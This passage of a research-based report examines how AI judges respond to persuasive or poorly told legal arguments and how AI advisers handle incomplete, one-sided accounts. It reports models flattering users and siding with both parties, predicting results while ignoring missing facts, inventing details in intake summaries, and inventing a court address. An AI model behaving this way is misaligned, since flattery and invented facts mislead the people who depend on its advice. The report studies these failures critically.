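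In a second version of the one-sided trials, the judge could also see its own earlier answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched 55% of the time instead of 11%. This looks like the familiar tendency of chatbots to agree with a user who pushes back, though a judge hearing two parties has no single user to agree with.

Suttle and Lillis also reran the contests between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Eight of the 20 judges consistently favoured either the party presented first or the one presented second. Mistral Small had the strongest bias, choosing the first party only 35% of the time.

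Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because the models don't always give the same answer twice. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across cases. Its 11% change rate may therefore not be an order effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which implies disagreement in only 3% to 6% of cases, so its 18% change rate looks like a real effect of order. The comparison is rough because a model may be less consistent when it has arguments to weigh.

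An order effect could be unfair to a whole class of people, even though it has nothing to do with anyone's skill. If a court always puts the claimant first, an AI judge that leans towards the second party will favour defendants in every kind of case. The court could easily guard against this by running each case in both orders and sending it to a human whenever the results differ.

### Better law or better prose?

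An advocate may win by raising a legal point that the other side missed, or by making the same points more attractively. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to separate these two effects, but the results are weak.

One approach gave the advocates the real lawyers' arguments. If weaker advocates lose because they miss good points, this should help them catch up. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but the falls were small and none was statistically significant.

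A more direct test had the same model argue against itself, with only one side having seen the real lawyers' arguments. Two models served as advocates, each before the same four AI judges, making eight contests. The better-informed side won more often in all eight, but its win rate ranged from 51% to 68%, and only the 68% result was statistically significant on its own. If the contests were independent, that side would come out ahead in all eight by luck less than 1% of the time. They probably weren't independent, because the four judges seem to have read the same arguments, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

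Suttle and Lillis also compared US and Irish cases. AI models know more US law than Irish law, so their US arguments should differ more in legal quality. Persuadability was indeed higher for the US cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, but with only five cases from each country, the difference could easily come from the particular cases rather than the law.

Finally, two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments for the same party and said which one was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by guessing. Both graduates, like the AI judges, preferred GPT-5.1's arguments. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. Similarly, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports that when older models graded answers to a Polish exam for procurement adjudicators, their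 assessments often differed from those of the official examiners.

The AI judges may be responding to something that people with legal training don't value, but the two graduates barely agreed with each other, so they are a poor standard. Some AI judges had crude preferences about how many separate points an advocate made. One small Qwen model sided with the advocate who made more points 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro sided with the one who made fewer about 55% of the time. A party who knew which model was judging could take advantage of this by making more or fewer points.

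The legal content of an argument seems to matter somewhat, but nobody yet knows how much of a strong advocate's advantage comes from better legal arguments and how much from better writing.

### Can a sympathetic defendant sway an AI judge?

Litigants also try to win sympathy, and human judges sometimes give it when they shouldn't. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war crimes appeal adapted from a real one. The legal question was whether a commander who supplied an army was guilty of aiding its crimes if he hadn't specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

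The researchers varied whether an earlier decision on the same point supported upholding the conviction or overturning it. They also varied the defendant. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while others read about Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

The earlier decision had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45%. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character, so, as with the asylum officials, reading them wouldn't have revealed what influenced the decision.

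This experiment had only 31 judges, and later studies have had mixed results. Spamann (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, reports a larger version with 299 judges from seven countries, in which precedent again had very little effect, probably less than irrelevant facts about the defendant. But Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, found no sign that sympathy influenced 61 federal judges deciding a car accident case. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that judges rule more favourably for more sympathetic litigants.

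Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, put the war crimes case to GPT-4o 100 times. It tended to follow the precedent, and the defendant's character made no clear difference. It differed most from the human judges when the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was the remorseful Horvat. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40% of the human judges did. Telling it that real judges consider sympathy, and that it should too, didn't make it more lenient towards Horvat.

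Results from newer models varied more. Posner and Saran ran four of them on the complete documents, each at two levels of randomness in its answers. Sympathy affected the model's decisions in four of the eight runs, and in one of those four the model was harsher on the sympathetic man. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either level.

Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the subtle cues about the defendant because it worked partly from summaries. That explanation doesn't fit their method well, because the cues appeared only in the statement of facts and the parties' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. It seems more likely that models differ in how they respond to such cues, as they do with style.

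In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) then repeated the car accident experiment. A passenger had suffered injuries worth $750,000, but one of the two states whose law might apply capped this kind of damages at $250,000. The judge had to decide which state's law governed, using either a firm rule or a looser standard depending on the version.

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
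| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

None of the eight models tested showed a sympathy effect, but neither did the human judges, so this case can't show that AI is less easily swayed by sympathy. It mainly shows that the best models apply a legal test very consistently. Posner and Saran point out that the looser standard arguably left judges free to choose either state. Some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate attempts to fully compensate a badly injured woman.

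The war crimes case is therefore the best evidence that AI could be less swayed by sympathy than people are. Posner and Saran doubt that this makes GPT-4o a better judge, because it decided much as law students do. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), 91 students given the same case followed the law and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was. But experienced judges could be better than students at most of the job and still be worse at ignoring their sympathy for a defendant.

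Some evidence also points in the other direction. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in controversial criminal cases, making 432,000 decisions. The simulated jurors were generally more lenient towards defendants with backgrounds like their own and harsher towards those with opposite backgrounds. However, Wu had assigned the jurors their political outlooks, so the models may have been imitating human bias as instructed.

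Skilled advocacy may still sway an AI judge that resists sympathy. Gemini 3 Pro ignored the litigants' characters in both of Posner and Saran's cases, but when it judged Suttle and Lillis's appeals, the strongest advocate beat the weakest about two thirds of the time.

### Is this unfair if no answer is clearly right?

Persuadability arguably does little harm in hard cases. If the law would support either result, the loser hasn't been denied anything she was clearly entitled to, and somebody has to lose. Suttle and Lillis treat the acceptable amount of persuadability as a political question, which depends partly on how a society wants its courts to treat less able people.

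Appeal judges may disagree about a question that still has a right answer, though, and in that case a high persuadability score is bad. Suttle and Lillis put the stronger advocate on each side about equally often, so a judge that nearly always sides with that advocate must often side with the wrong party. In contests between two given advocates, a judge's accuracy can be at most 1 minus its persuadability score. DeepSeek-chat scored about 0.40 with GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, so it could have been right in at most about 60% of those trials.

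If a dispute has no right answer, accuracy can't justify rewarding the better advocate. A coin toss would give both parties the same chance of winning. A judge that scores 0.25 gives the better-represented party a 75% chance, and that party will often be the richer one.

The right to a hearing is a reason to accept a judge who can be somewhat persuaded, since a judge who is open to arguments will sometimes respond more to a good one than to a poor one. But that right doesn't require one side to have a better advocate than the other.

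### When one side has the better AI

AI could narrow the gap between advocates or widen it. A tenant who would once have written her own argument can now have a chatbot write it, which probably brings her much closer to a landlord with a lawyer. But the landlord can use AI too, and his may be better. GPT-5.1 came out only about a year and a half after GPT-4o, yet it won nine times out of ten when the two argued before DeepSeek-chat as the judge.

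Suppose a tribunal hears 10,000 deposit disputes, of which 1,000 are evenly balanced, and landlords always have the better AI advocate. If the AI judge scores 0.25 for the two advocates, landlords will win 750 of the balanced cases instead of 500. That changes only 2.5% of all results, but 250 tenants lose because they used a worse advocate.

The gap between stronger and weaker advocates may be larger in a live hearing than on paper. *LegalWorld (2026)*, which tests AI lawyers at successive stages of simulated cases, finds that all the models are worse at courtroom advocacy than at drafting, with a larger difference for the weaker models. A tenant whose chatbot writes a good claim might therefore still do badly once her opponent responds.

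Less scrupulous advocates might gain even more. Suttle and Lillis told their advocates to be honest, but real filings already contain invented cases. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models legal texts containing misleading changes. The models tended to rely on the false text rather than on what they had learned in training, and larger models were more prone to this. AI judges may also be poor at noticing misconduct. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), which simulated judges questioning advocates, even the best models challenged fewer than 40% of breaches of courtroom decorum, and they did much worse when an advocate switched sides.

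As one remedy, the tribunal could have the same AI advocate write the best argument for each party, alongside whatever the parties submit. This would keep the judge open to argument while removing much of the difference in skill. It would do little about missing facts, because the advocate can't use facts that nobody has given it.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, and Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis had finished their follow-up tests. The larger models were much harder to sway than the small ones in the one-sided trials, so current judges may well be harder to sway too. Current advocates are probably also more persuasive, and it isn't clear from the older results which change matters more. Suttle and Lillis didn't show their arguments to human judges, so it isn't known whether a good advocate gains more before an AI judge or a human one.

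## How do AI advisers handle a muddled, incomplete or one-sided account?

AI advisers often answer without a fact they need, and they tend to accept the user's side of a dispute. Muddled writing seems to cause errors too, but there is less evidence for this, especially for legal advice.

A judge usually has documents and hears from both sides, while a chatbot may have only what one person thought worth typing. Suppose the tenant with the burnt worktop asks a chatbot whether she can get her deposit back, and doesn't mention the signed inventory. It may tell her that she can't prove the burn was already there. If she then gives up, no court will see her claim, so her loss won't be counted in win rates. But a chatbot has time to ask her questions, while a busy magistrate may not.

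### Tests that use tidy questions

Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that the standard tests of legal AI skip the hardest part of helping someone without a lawyer. The questions give the relevant facts in a sensible order, leave out the irrelevant ones and make clear what needs deciding. A lawyer ordinarily does that work. High scores may therefore indicate how useful a model is to lawyers, but not how useful it is to people who bury or omit the important facts.

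They tried making 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law exam questions, a little more like lay accounts. They did this in three ways:

- adding a typo every two, three or four words
- putting 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it
- putting two such sentences between each sentence of the question and each possible answer

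Lou and Shin tested three small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. The changes generally made all three less accurate and also affected which one did best. Lou and Shin show the drops only in graphs and don't draw firm conclusions from them.

They are right to be cautious with so few questions. Suppose a model gets 10 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 5 right that it had previously missed. Its accuracy has fallen by 5 points, but a change at least that large in either direction would happen by chance about 30% of the time.

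The altered questions aren't much like real accounts, either. Few people misspell every fourth word, and a sentence about scenery is easy for a model to identify as irrelevant. Lou and Shin chose scenery for that reason, and expect the irrelevant parts of a real story to cause more errors. This seems plausible, because a broken boiler could matter in a dispute with a landlord. They also cite a 2024 study in which models used information well at the beginning or end of a long text but much less well in the middle. Our tenant put her inventory in the middle of her account. Newer models may have less trouble with this, but Lou and Shin knew of no study that had tested lay-style legal accounts across several areas of law.

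### When the decisive fact is missing

The evidence on omissions is better. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had students read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes and then write to a legal adviser from memory. Students without legal training left out at least one of two decisive facts in 44% of their messages, compared with 21% for law students. The researchers then gave incomplete messages to three models and had another AI model classify the replies.

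| Reply to an incomplete account | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed out that information was missing | 7% | 6% | 4% |
| Explained how the answer depended on the missing fact | 32% | 35% | 27% |
| Gave general advice that ignored the gap | 20% | 25% | 32% |
| Predicted the result anyway | 41% | 34% | 36% |

*LexPilot* emphasises the first row, which makes the models look worse than they are. A reply in the second row can be good advice. If a chatbot tells the tenant she'll probably win if she has a signed inventory, she learns what to look for. But even if we count both rows as acceptable, most replies ignored the gap.

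One of the bad replies went to a farmer whose neighbour's sheep had eaten his crops. He had taken one of her sheep in return, the police had mediated, and both had signed a document. A few days later she took 500 bundles of his cornstalks, and he wanted to sue her for 4,500 yuan. Kimi-K2.5's reply was that he could "absolutely sue her" and that his anger was justified. It included no question about the document's terms, although he might have agreed to give her the cornstalks.

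Where someone lives can matter just as much. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. A reply that she generally has 30 days to file a claim sounds helpful, but nobody has established which jurisdiction's deadline applies.

Models fail in similar ways on American legal questions. *InsufficiencyBench* (Vincent, Calloway and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on questions from 24 US jurisdictions with important facts removed. The median model identified only 44% of the missing facts. Models either hedged about everything or assumed a fact without saying so and answered. Hedging about everything is safer, but it isn't much use to a tenant who has supplied all the facts needed for an answer.

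### Does it help if the chatbot asks?

Models give better answers when they ask for missing facts, but those answers are still not as good as the ones they give when they have the whole account from the start. The main *LexPilot* test used 432 real judgments, each with one consultation that included the decisive facts and another that left them out. The models predicted whether the court had granted each of the plaintiff's claims in full, in part or not at all. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement with the court and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

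| Model | Incomplete account, no questions | Incomplete account, up to three rounds of questions | Complete account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Asking questions recovered between 26% and 40% of the difference between an incomplete account and a complete one. The AI advisers were explicitly told to ask when something was missing, and an AI model played a fully cooperative client, so questions may recover less in an ordinary conversation.

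The models also had trouble thinking of the right question. When the researchers required them to ask one, even Claude Opus 5, the best performer, failed in 26% of cases to produce a useful question in two attempts. Claude scored 0.39 after conversations that didn't bring out the missing facts, lower than the 0.43 it scored without asking any questions. Perhaps the model gave too much weight to what the client did tell it.

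Lou and Shin worry that better legal AI could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because those who can supply a well-prepared account will benefit most. Among the ten models in *LexPilot*, the three that did best with complete accounts also lost the most when facts were missing, about 0.2 points each, compared with 0.06 to 0.17 for the others. But two of those three were still the best at predicting from incomplete accounts. A stronger model may therefore help people who leave facts out, but help those who give complete accounts even more.

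### Good alone, bad with people

The best evidence on real users comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. In one, a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

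When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than people who weren't assigned a chatbot. People assigned a chatbot were also no better at choosing what to do.

The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, apparently mainly because users hadn't given enough information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and users added more symptoms later in just 7 of those. This is another example of the missing-fact effect, and it happened even though participants had just read a full description of the case.

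The larger loss came afterwards, when users failed to pick out the right answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39% were correct, so people did little better than they would have by choosing at random from the chatbot's suggestions. A litigant could easily have the same problem. If a chatbot mentions three possible claims against a garage, someone like Miss Harrell still has to work out which one fits her case.

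Small differences in wording sometimes led to very different advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The participants weren't actually ill, and a frightened patient might describe symptoms more carefully or less carefully. The models date from 2024, and current ones probably ask better questions. But Bean and colleagues also found that two common substitutes for testing on people, medical exam questions and simulated patients, didn't predict how people would do. The simulated patients, played by an AI model, identified a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real users, and found different scenarios easy. The legal tests with simulated clients may therefore be too optimistic as well.

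### Hearing only one side

A persuasive storyteller could get worse advice than a clumsy one. She needs to hear about the weaknesses in her case before her opponent points them out, and an adviser who is won over by her one-sided story may not warn her about them. This harm is specific to advice, since a judge who is won over would favour her.

Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on each post had blamed the writer, but the models cleared the writer in 42% of cases on average, with rates from 18% to 65% across models. For example, one person had left their picnic rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called their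 attempt to clean up "commendable".

A top comment on Reddit is a crude standard of right and wrong, but the Reddit users had also heard only the writer's side and still found fault with it. The models often overlooked faults that were visible in the writer's own account, so the lack of the other person's version wasn't the only reason they were misled.

In a second set of questions, Cheng and colleagues counted how often models comforted the user or softened their advice. *FIGS* (2026) objects that such measures count warmth as sycophancy. A good adviser can be sympathetic and still tell a client that she will lose.

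A fairer test gives the model the same conflict from each side. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 pairs of accounts and counted how often a model sided with both people. DeepSeek did so for 82.3% of the pairs through developer access and 43% through the public chat app. The models had to give one of two verdicts, so the figures may include some conflicts in which a model would otherwise have split the blame, but 82.3% is still very high.

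DeepSeek was unusual in being less sycophantic on this measure in its app than through developer access. The apps were generally more sycophantic across the four models and all the measures, including softened criticism and acceptance of the user's framing. Most researchers test models through developer access, so they may be underestimating the sycophancy the public encounters.

Lawyers' clients bring a legal theory as well as a grievance, and models tend to accept both. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DLawBench*, had 26 models interview simulated clients and write a legal memo. The clients' stories came from 461 Chinese and US cases, and legal experts had recorded where the court disagreed with the client. In one case, a worker had signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan on the day he left hospital. He believed that the agreement was invalid, which was a weak argument. A much better one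 was that it was grossly unfair, because he had signed before anyone assessed his disability and for far less than the law entitled him to. An appeal court had cancelled the agreement on that ground. One model adopted the worker's theory and also multiplied the settlement by ten.

That model was fairly weak, but stronger ones made similar mistakes. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the relevant facts and made no unsupported claims, but its memo resolved none of the legal issues. The model had followed the client's view that his employer had underpaid his wages, without first checking whether anyone had promised him the bonus. A client would have little reason to doubt such a memo, because everything in it matches what he knows.

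*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which people who received sycophantic advice about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were much smaller when participants discussed a real conflict of their own than when they read an invented one. If the same happens in legal disputes, a tenant and a landlord might each reject a reasonable settlement because their own chatbots agreed with them.

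### Do some users get worse answers?

Some users seem to get worse answers, though the most direct evidence is old. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* that every model they tested was less accurate for users with less education, weaker English or both. People with little formal education who were also non-native speakers fared worst. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often. The researchers told the models about each user's background, whereas a chatbot usually has to infer this from how someone writes.

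Newer models may have improved, but the results on German dialects and medical triage suggest that we shouldn't assume so.

*DLawBench* is more recent and comes closer to testing narrative skill. It simulated each client with four different manners while keeping the client's beliefs about the case the same. The cooperative client volunteered information, the dependent one deferred to the lawyer and didn't know what mattered, the withdrawn one gave short, reluctant answers, and the adversarial one pushed back. The models gathered less information from dependent and withdrawn clients and wrote worse memos for them, but did nearly as well with adversarial clients as with cooperative ones.

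The Swedish employment officers did the opposite, giving extra time to a jobseeker who seemed insecure and passive. The models seem to slow down and help a struggling person too rarely, and sometimes fill gaps in the account themselves. In one case about a published photo, a withdrawn client gave evasive answers about whether anyone could identify the person in it. Kimi-K2.6 treated the person as identifiable anyway, which made the claim look stronger than it was.

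### Compared with what?

Most people who ask a chatbot about a legal problem don't have a lawyer to ask instead. Lou and Shin cite figures showing that about three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve someone without a lawyer. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), which tested AI advice on Czech family law, notes that many people can't afford legal help. For them, an AI adviser that often misses an important fact could still be far better than no adviser.

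However, people without a chatbot can usually search the internet, ask a friend or read a court's guidance. In the medical study, those who relied on such methods did at least as well as those with a chatbot. Law may be different, because rules vary from place to place and a search engine won't apply them to someone's own story. To find out, researchers would have to run a similar trial with legal problems and current models.

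Users' own reports aren't enough to determine how AI advisers handle muddled, incomplete or one-sided accounts. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines Reddit posts about AI legal advice, 44.4% of which involve an ordinary person in a dispute with a company or institution. Users reported good results less often when their opponents had more formal legal representation. Among posts describing incorrect legal information, 15% reported a good result and 10% a bad one. One user nearly failed to serve papers on a defendant because the chatbot had invented a court address.

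People eventually discover that an address was invented, so they can report it. A tenant who loses her deposit because a chatbot never asked about an inventory may not learn that the inventory mattered, and could still recommend the chatbot to her friends.

The risk depends heavily on what she asks. A chatbot needs almost no information about her to explain what a small claims court does or to list the documents tenants usually need, and that list might remind her of the inventory. But if she asks whether to drop her claim, the answer depends on facts she may have left out, and a confident answer could easily be worse than none.

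## Does structured intake make outcomes depend less on storytelling?

Structured intake probably makes outcomes depend less on storytelling, because the right question can bring out a fact that a weak storyteller would leave out. It does much less to reduce the effect of differences in wording. The evidence is strongest for job interviews and weak for courts, and tests of AI interviewers have mostly used simulated applicants.

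Structured intake means collecting an account through set questions, forms or a guided interview instead of free narrative. In the *LexPilot* writing test by Zhang and colleagues, students without legal training included 68.1% of the key facts and law students included 86.6%. The law students' messages were only about 10% longer, so the main difference was knowing which facts to include. Both groups left out key facts, so good questions would help both. The gap would narrow only if the lay students gained more, which seems likely because they had left out more.

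### A form for the deposit claim

A court designs a form by listing the facts required by the rule that decides the claim. It writes a question for each fact, asks for evidence, and accepts "I don't know" as an answer. The form ends with space for anything else the person wants to say. The form for the tenant with the burnt worktop might look like this.

| Fact that matters | Question | Evidence to ask for |
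|---|---|---|
| She paid a deposit | How much did you pay, and when? | Receipt or bank statement |
| The landlord kept it | How much has he kept, and what reason did he give? | His letter or messages |
| Condition at the start | What was the worktop like when you moved in? | Any list you both signed, dated photographs |
| Condition at the end | What was it like when you left? | Photographs |

The third row could save her claim. In the invented figures, the inventory raised a plainly written claim's chances from 30% to 66%, compared with 70% for a polished one. A question that always elicited the inventory would remove the 36 points of the gap due to the missing fact, leaving only the 4 points due to wording. Short answer boxes might reduce those a little by leaving less room for prose.

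Some tenants may not remember the inventory even when asked about it. If only half of such tenants did, the group as a whole would win 48% of its claims on average, still 22 percentage points below the polished version.

The "I don't know" option can prevent a wrong conclusion. Suppose the tenant can't remember whether she signed a list. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", she may tick "no", and the decider will conclude that no list exists. If she can tick "I don't know", the court can ask the landlord, who signed the list too and may have a copy.

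AI interviewers can make the same mistake. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists checked AI-run interviews for invented details, including symptoms that the summary listed as confirmed or denied when nobody had discussed them. They found such errors in 5 of 60 interviews by an ordinary model and 1 of 60 by a version trained for the task. That difference could be due to chance, but it is dangerous for a summary to say that a patient denied suicidal thoughts when nobody asked about them.

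### Forms and guided interviews

In a guided interview, software asks a few questions at a time, uses the answers to choose the next ones, and fills in the documents. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) reports that LawHelp Interactive, a free American service, has produced more than a million sets of documents a year this way. That shows that people use the service, but not that they win more often.

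Lauritsen and Westermann consider structured intake tools very good at collecting facts but poor at helping people write long passages. In Washington State's online interview for people seeking protection from domestic violence, for example, the applicant reaches an empty box halfway through a very detailed questionnaire and has to describe what happened, with little help. Her storytelling skill therefore still matters in what may be the most important part of the application.

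The indirect evidence on outcomes from the New Zealand mock portal, the federal courts' reforms and the Massachusetts eviction trial is discouraging. But none of these studies compared a good form with a blank page, so forms may still have helped.

Many forms also leave the hardest judgement, which facts are relevant, to the litigant. IAALS's *Built for Lawyers, Not People* draws on 15 years of interviews with people who represented themselves, and reports that they find court forms difficult even in plain language and often don't know which information is relevant. A box labelled "facts supporting your claim" won't help someone who doesn't know which facts those are, but a specific question such as "Did you both sign a list when you moved in?" would. One judge told IAALS's researchers that missing information "absolutely" affects outcomes.

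### Judges who ask the questions

A judge can follow up an unexpected answer, as the Denver referee did when he questioned the man with the scratched bed. Lawyers call this active judging. It goes against the adversarial tradition, in which each side presents its own case and the judge mostly listens. *Legal-Lay Discourse and Procedural Justice in Family and County Courts* (Grieshofer, 2024) discusses alternatives, including investigative courts, where the judge takes charge of finding the facts, and enabling approaches, where the judge helps people take part.

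It is hard to say how much active judging changes results. In American unemployment appeals, an offer of a lawyer made little difference. Besides claimants' high win rate, one reason may be that the officials who hear these appeals generally question claimants themselves.

Active judging could also make the result depend on which judge hears the case. The Denver referee knew which questions to ask, while the Durham magistrate in the case of the ruined suit apparently didn't. A short list of questions for each common type of claim would make judges more consistent. Asking both parties the same questions would also answer the complaint that a judge who questions one side is helping it.

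### Structured interviews in hiring

Employers have tested structured questioning far more thoroughly than courts have. In a structured job interview, the interviewer asks every candidate much the same questions and scores the answers against a common standard. An unstructured interview is closer to an ordinary conversation.

*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-estimated how well different hiring methods predict job performance, and concluded that earlier research had overestimated the validity of many of them. Validity here is the correlation between a candidate's score and later performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

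| | Structured interviews | Unstructured interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average validity | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Range expected in 80% of settings | 0.18 to 0.66 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Average gap between Black and white candidates' scores, in standard deviations | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Structured interviews had the highest average validity of the methods Sackett and colleagues compared. Based on the squared correlations, structured interviews account for about 18% of the variation in performance, compared with 4% for unstructured interviews.

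The racial gap also shrinks, but most of it remains. Suppose an employer sets the pass mark so that half of white candidates pass. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 41% of Black candidates would pass a structured interview and 37% an unstructured one.

The closest these data come to measuring a good storyteller's advantage is the correlation between cognitive ability and interview scores, which in older estimates is 0.30 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. So candidates with higher cognitive ability seem to have a slightly smaller advantage in structured interviews. But many structured interviews ask candidates to describe something they did in a past job, which presumably favors good storytellers.

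Results also vary a lot around the average. *Structured interviews moving beyond mean validity* calls this variation concerning and argues for more research into its causes. An office that adopts structured questions shouldn't assume that its version will perform as well as the average one.

### Free recall in asylum interviews

In asylum cases, a fact that the interviewer doesn't draw out may never emerge. *Credibility Assessment in Asylum Procedures* (Gyulai, Kagan and colleagues, 2013), a training manual for officials, explains that witnesses are seldom available, officials can't visit the scene, and persecutors won't supply documents proving what they did.

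European guidance for asylum officials recommends letting applicants give a free account first and then asking more specific questions. In the 1980s, psychologists developed a similar method, the cognitive interview, for police to use with witnesses. The witness pictures the surroundings and describes the event without interruption before the interviewer asks about particular points. In 1999, Günter Köhnken and colleagues pooled 55 comparisons of cognitive and ordinary interviews. Cognitive interviews produced many more correct details and slightly more incorrect ones, and the share of details that were correct was about the same in both.

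This suggests that a better interviewer could have learned more from Faisal, whose account of a militia's threats Finnish officials dismissed as superficial. But most of the witnesses in those experiments had watched a film or a staged event, while an asylum applicant may be describing a traumatic event from years ago through an interpreter.

A fuller account could count against an honest applicant. If people change details at the average rate of the refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia, someone who gives 20 details will have about 6 discrepancies between interviews, and someone who gives 40 will have about 13. Officials who only count discrepancies would trust the second person less, although both are equally reliable.

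### AI interviewers

An AI interviewer can let people tell their story freely and then ask about whatever is missing. *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) describes one built for four legal aid programmes in Missouri. Tenants describe their housing problem in their own words, and GPT-4-turbo can ask up to ten follow-up questions before saying whether they probably qualify for help. Ordinary software handles fixed rules such as location.

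Tenants used the tool in a pilot, but Steenhuis and Westermann evaluated it on invented cases. They first gave eight models written scenarios and the legal aid programmes' rules. In 384 decisions, the models wrongly turned someone away only 3 times, and their most common mistake was asking an unnecessary question. The researchers then played tenants who revealed their stories a little at a time. A legal aid attorney reviewed 11 of these conversations and judged the result correct in 8, but thought 7 lacked a useful follow-up question. For example, the tool didn't recognise how serious a flimsy door or lock could be. The attorney gave the tool full marks for clarity and overall satisfaction despite these gaps, so an expert can rate an interview highly even when it misses useful questions.

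Human interviewers miss things too. In two cases where GPT-4-turbo seemed to be wrong, the researchers found that they had misread the rules themselves.

In *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, Steenhuis and Harvey (2026) tested a tool that refers people to the right kind of lawyer, using scenarios in which a hidden fact changed the answer. In one, a man has hurt his knee, which sounds like an ordinary injury claim until he mentions that he was stocking shelves at work. Cheap models wrote poor questions, and better instructions didn't solve the problem. After the researchers added GPT-5, the questions brought out useful facts and the referrals became more accurate. This test didn't involve real applicants either, because an AI model decided whether each question was good enough to reveal the hidden fact. Steenhuis (2025) notes that a wrong referral can lead someone to lose a home or custody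 of a child.

Lauritsen and Westermann gave GPT-4o 15 faulty texts, including tenants' letters to landlords, and its questions covered all the missing information for 14 of them. The researchers answered those questions themselves, knowing exactly what was missing, yet only 10 of the finished documents met all the requirements.

In *LexPilot*'s simulated consultations, three leading models recovered only 53% to 59% of the accuracy they had lost because the account was incomplete, even when questions brought out the decisive facts. This may be because the facts were scattered across the conversation. An interviewer may therefore need to organize the answers into a clear account before anyone decides the case.

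The psychiatric study came closest to real conversation. Schmidgall and colleagues trained a small Google model on simulated patients. They then had 32 psychiatrists play patients who held back important facts until the interviewer asked the right questions or earned their trust. Other psychiatrists, who didn't know which model was which, preferred the trained model's interview in 46 of 60 pairs. The trained model's interviews typically took 60 turns, compared with 8 for the untrained model.

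With AI patients, the trained model still omitted at least one critical question in 60.6% of interviews, down from 96.9% before training. This standard is strict because one omission from a long checklist counts as a failure. But in a separate test with hard-to-assess patients, the trained model also failed to recommend urgent enough care in 12.9% of cases.

Schmidgall and colleagues also tested the trained model with AI patients in place of the psychiatrists who had acted as patients. The model needed only 16 turns, and the same automated grader gave it higher scores. AI patients apparently give up information more easily than psychiatrists playing the role. Getting information from real patients could be harder still, since real patients did far worse with chatbots than simulated patients did in the medical study by Bean and colleagues.

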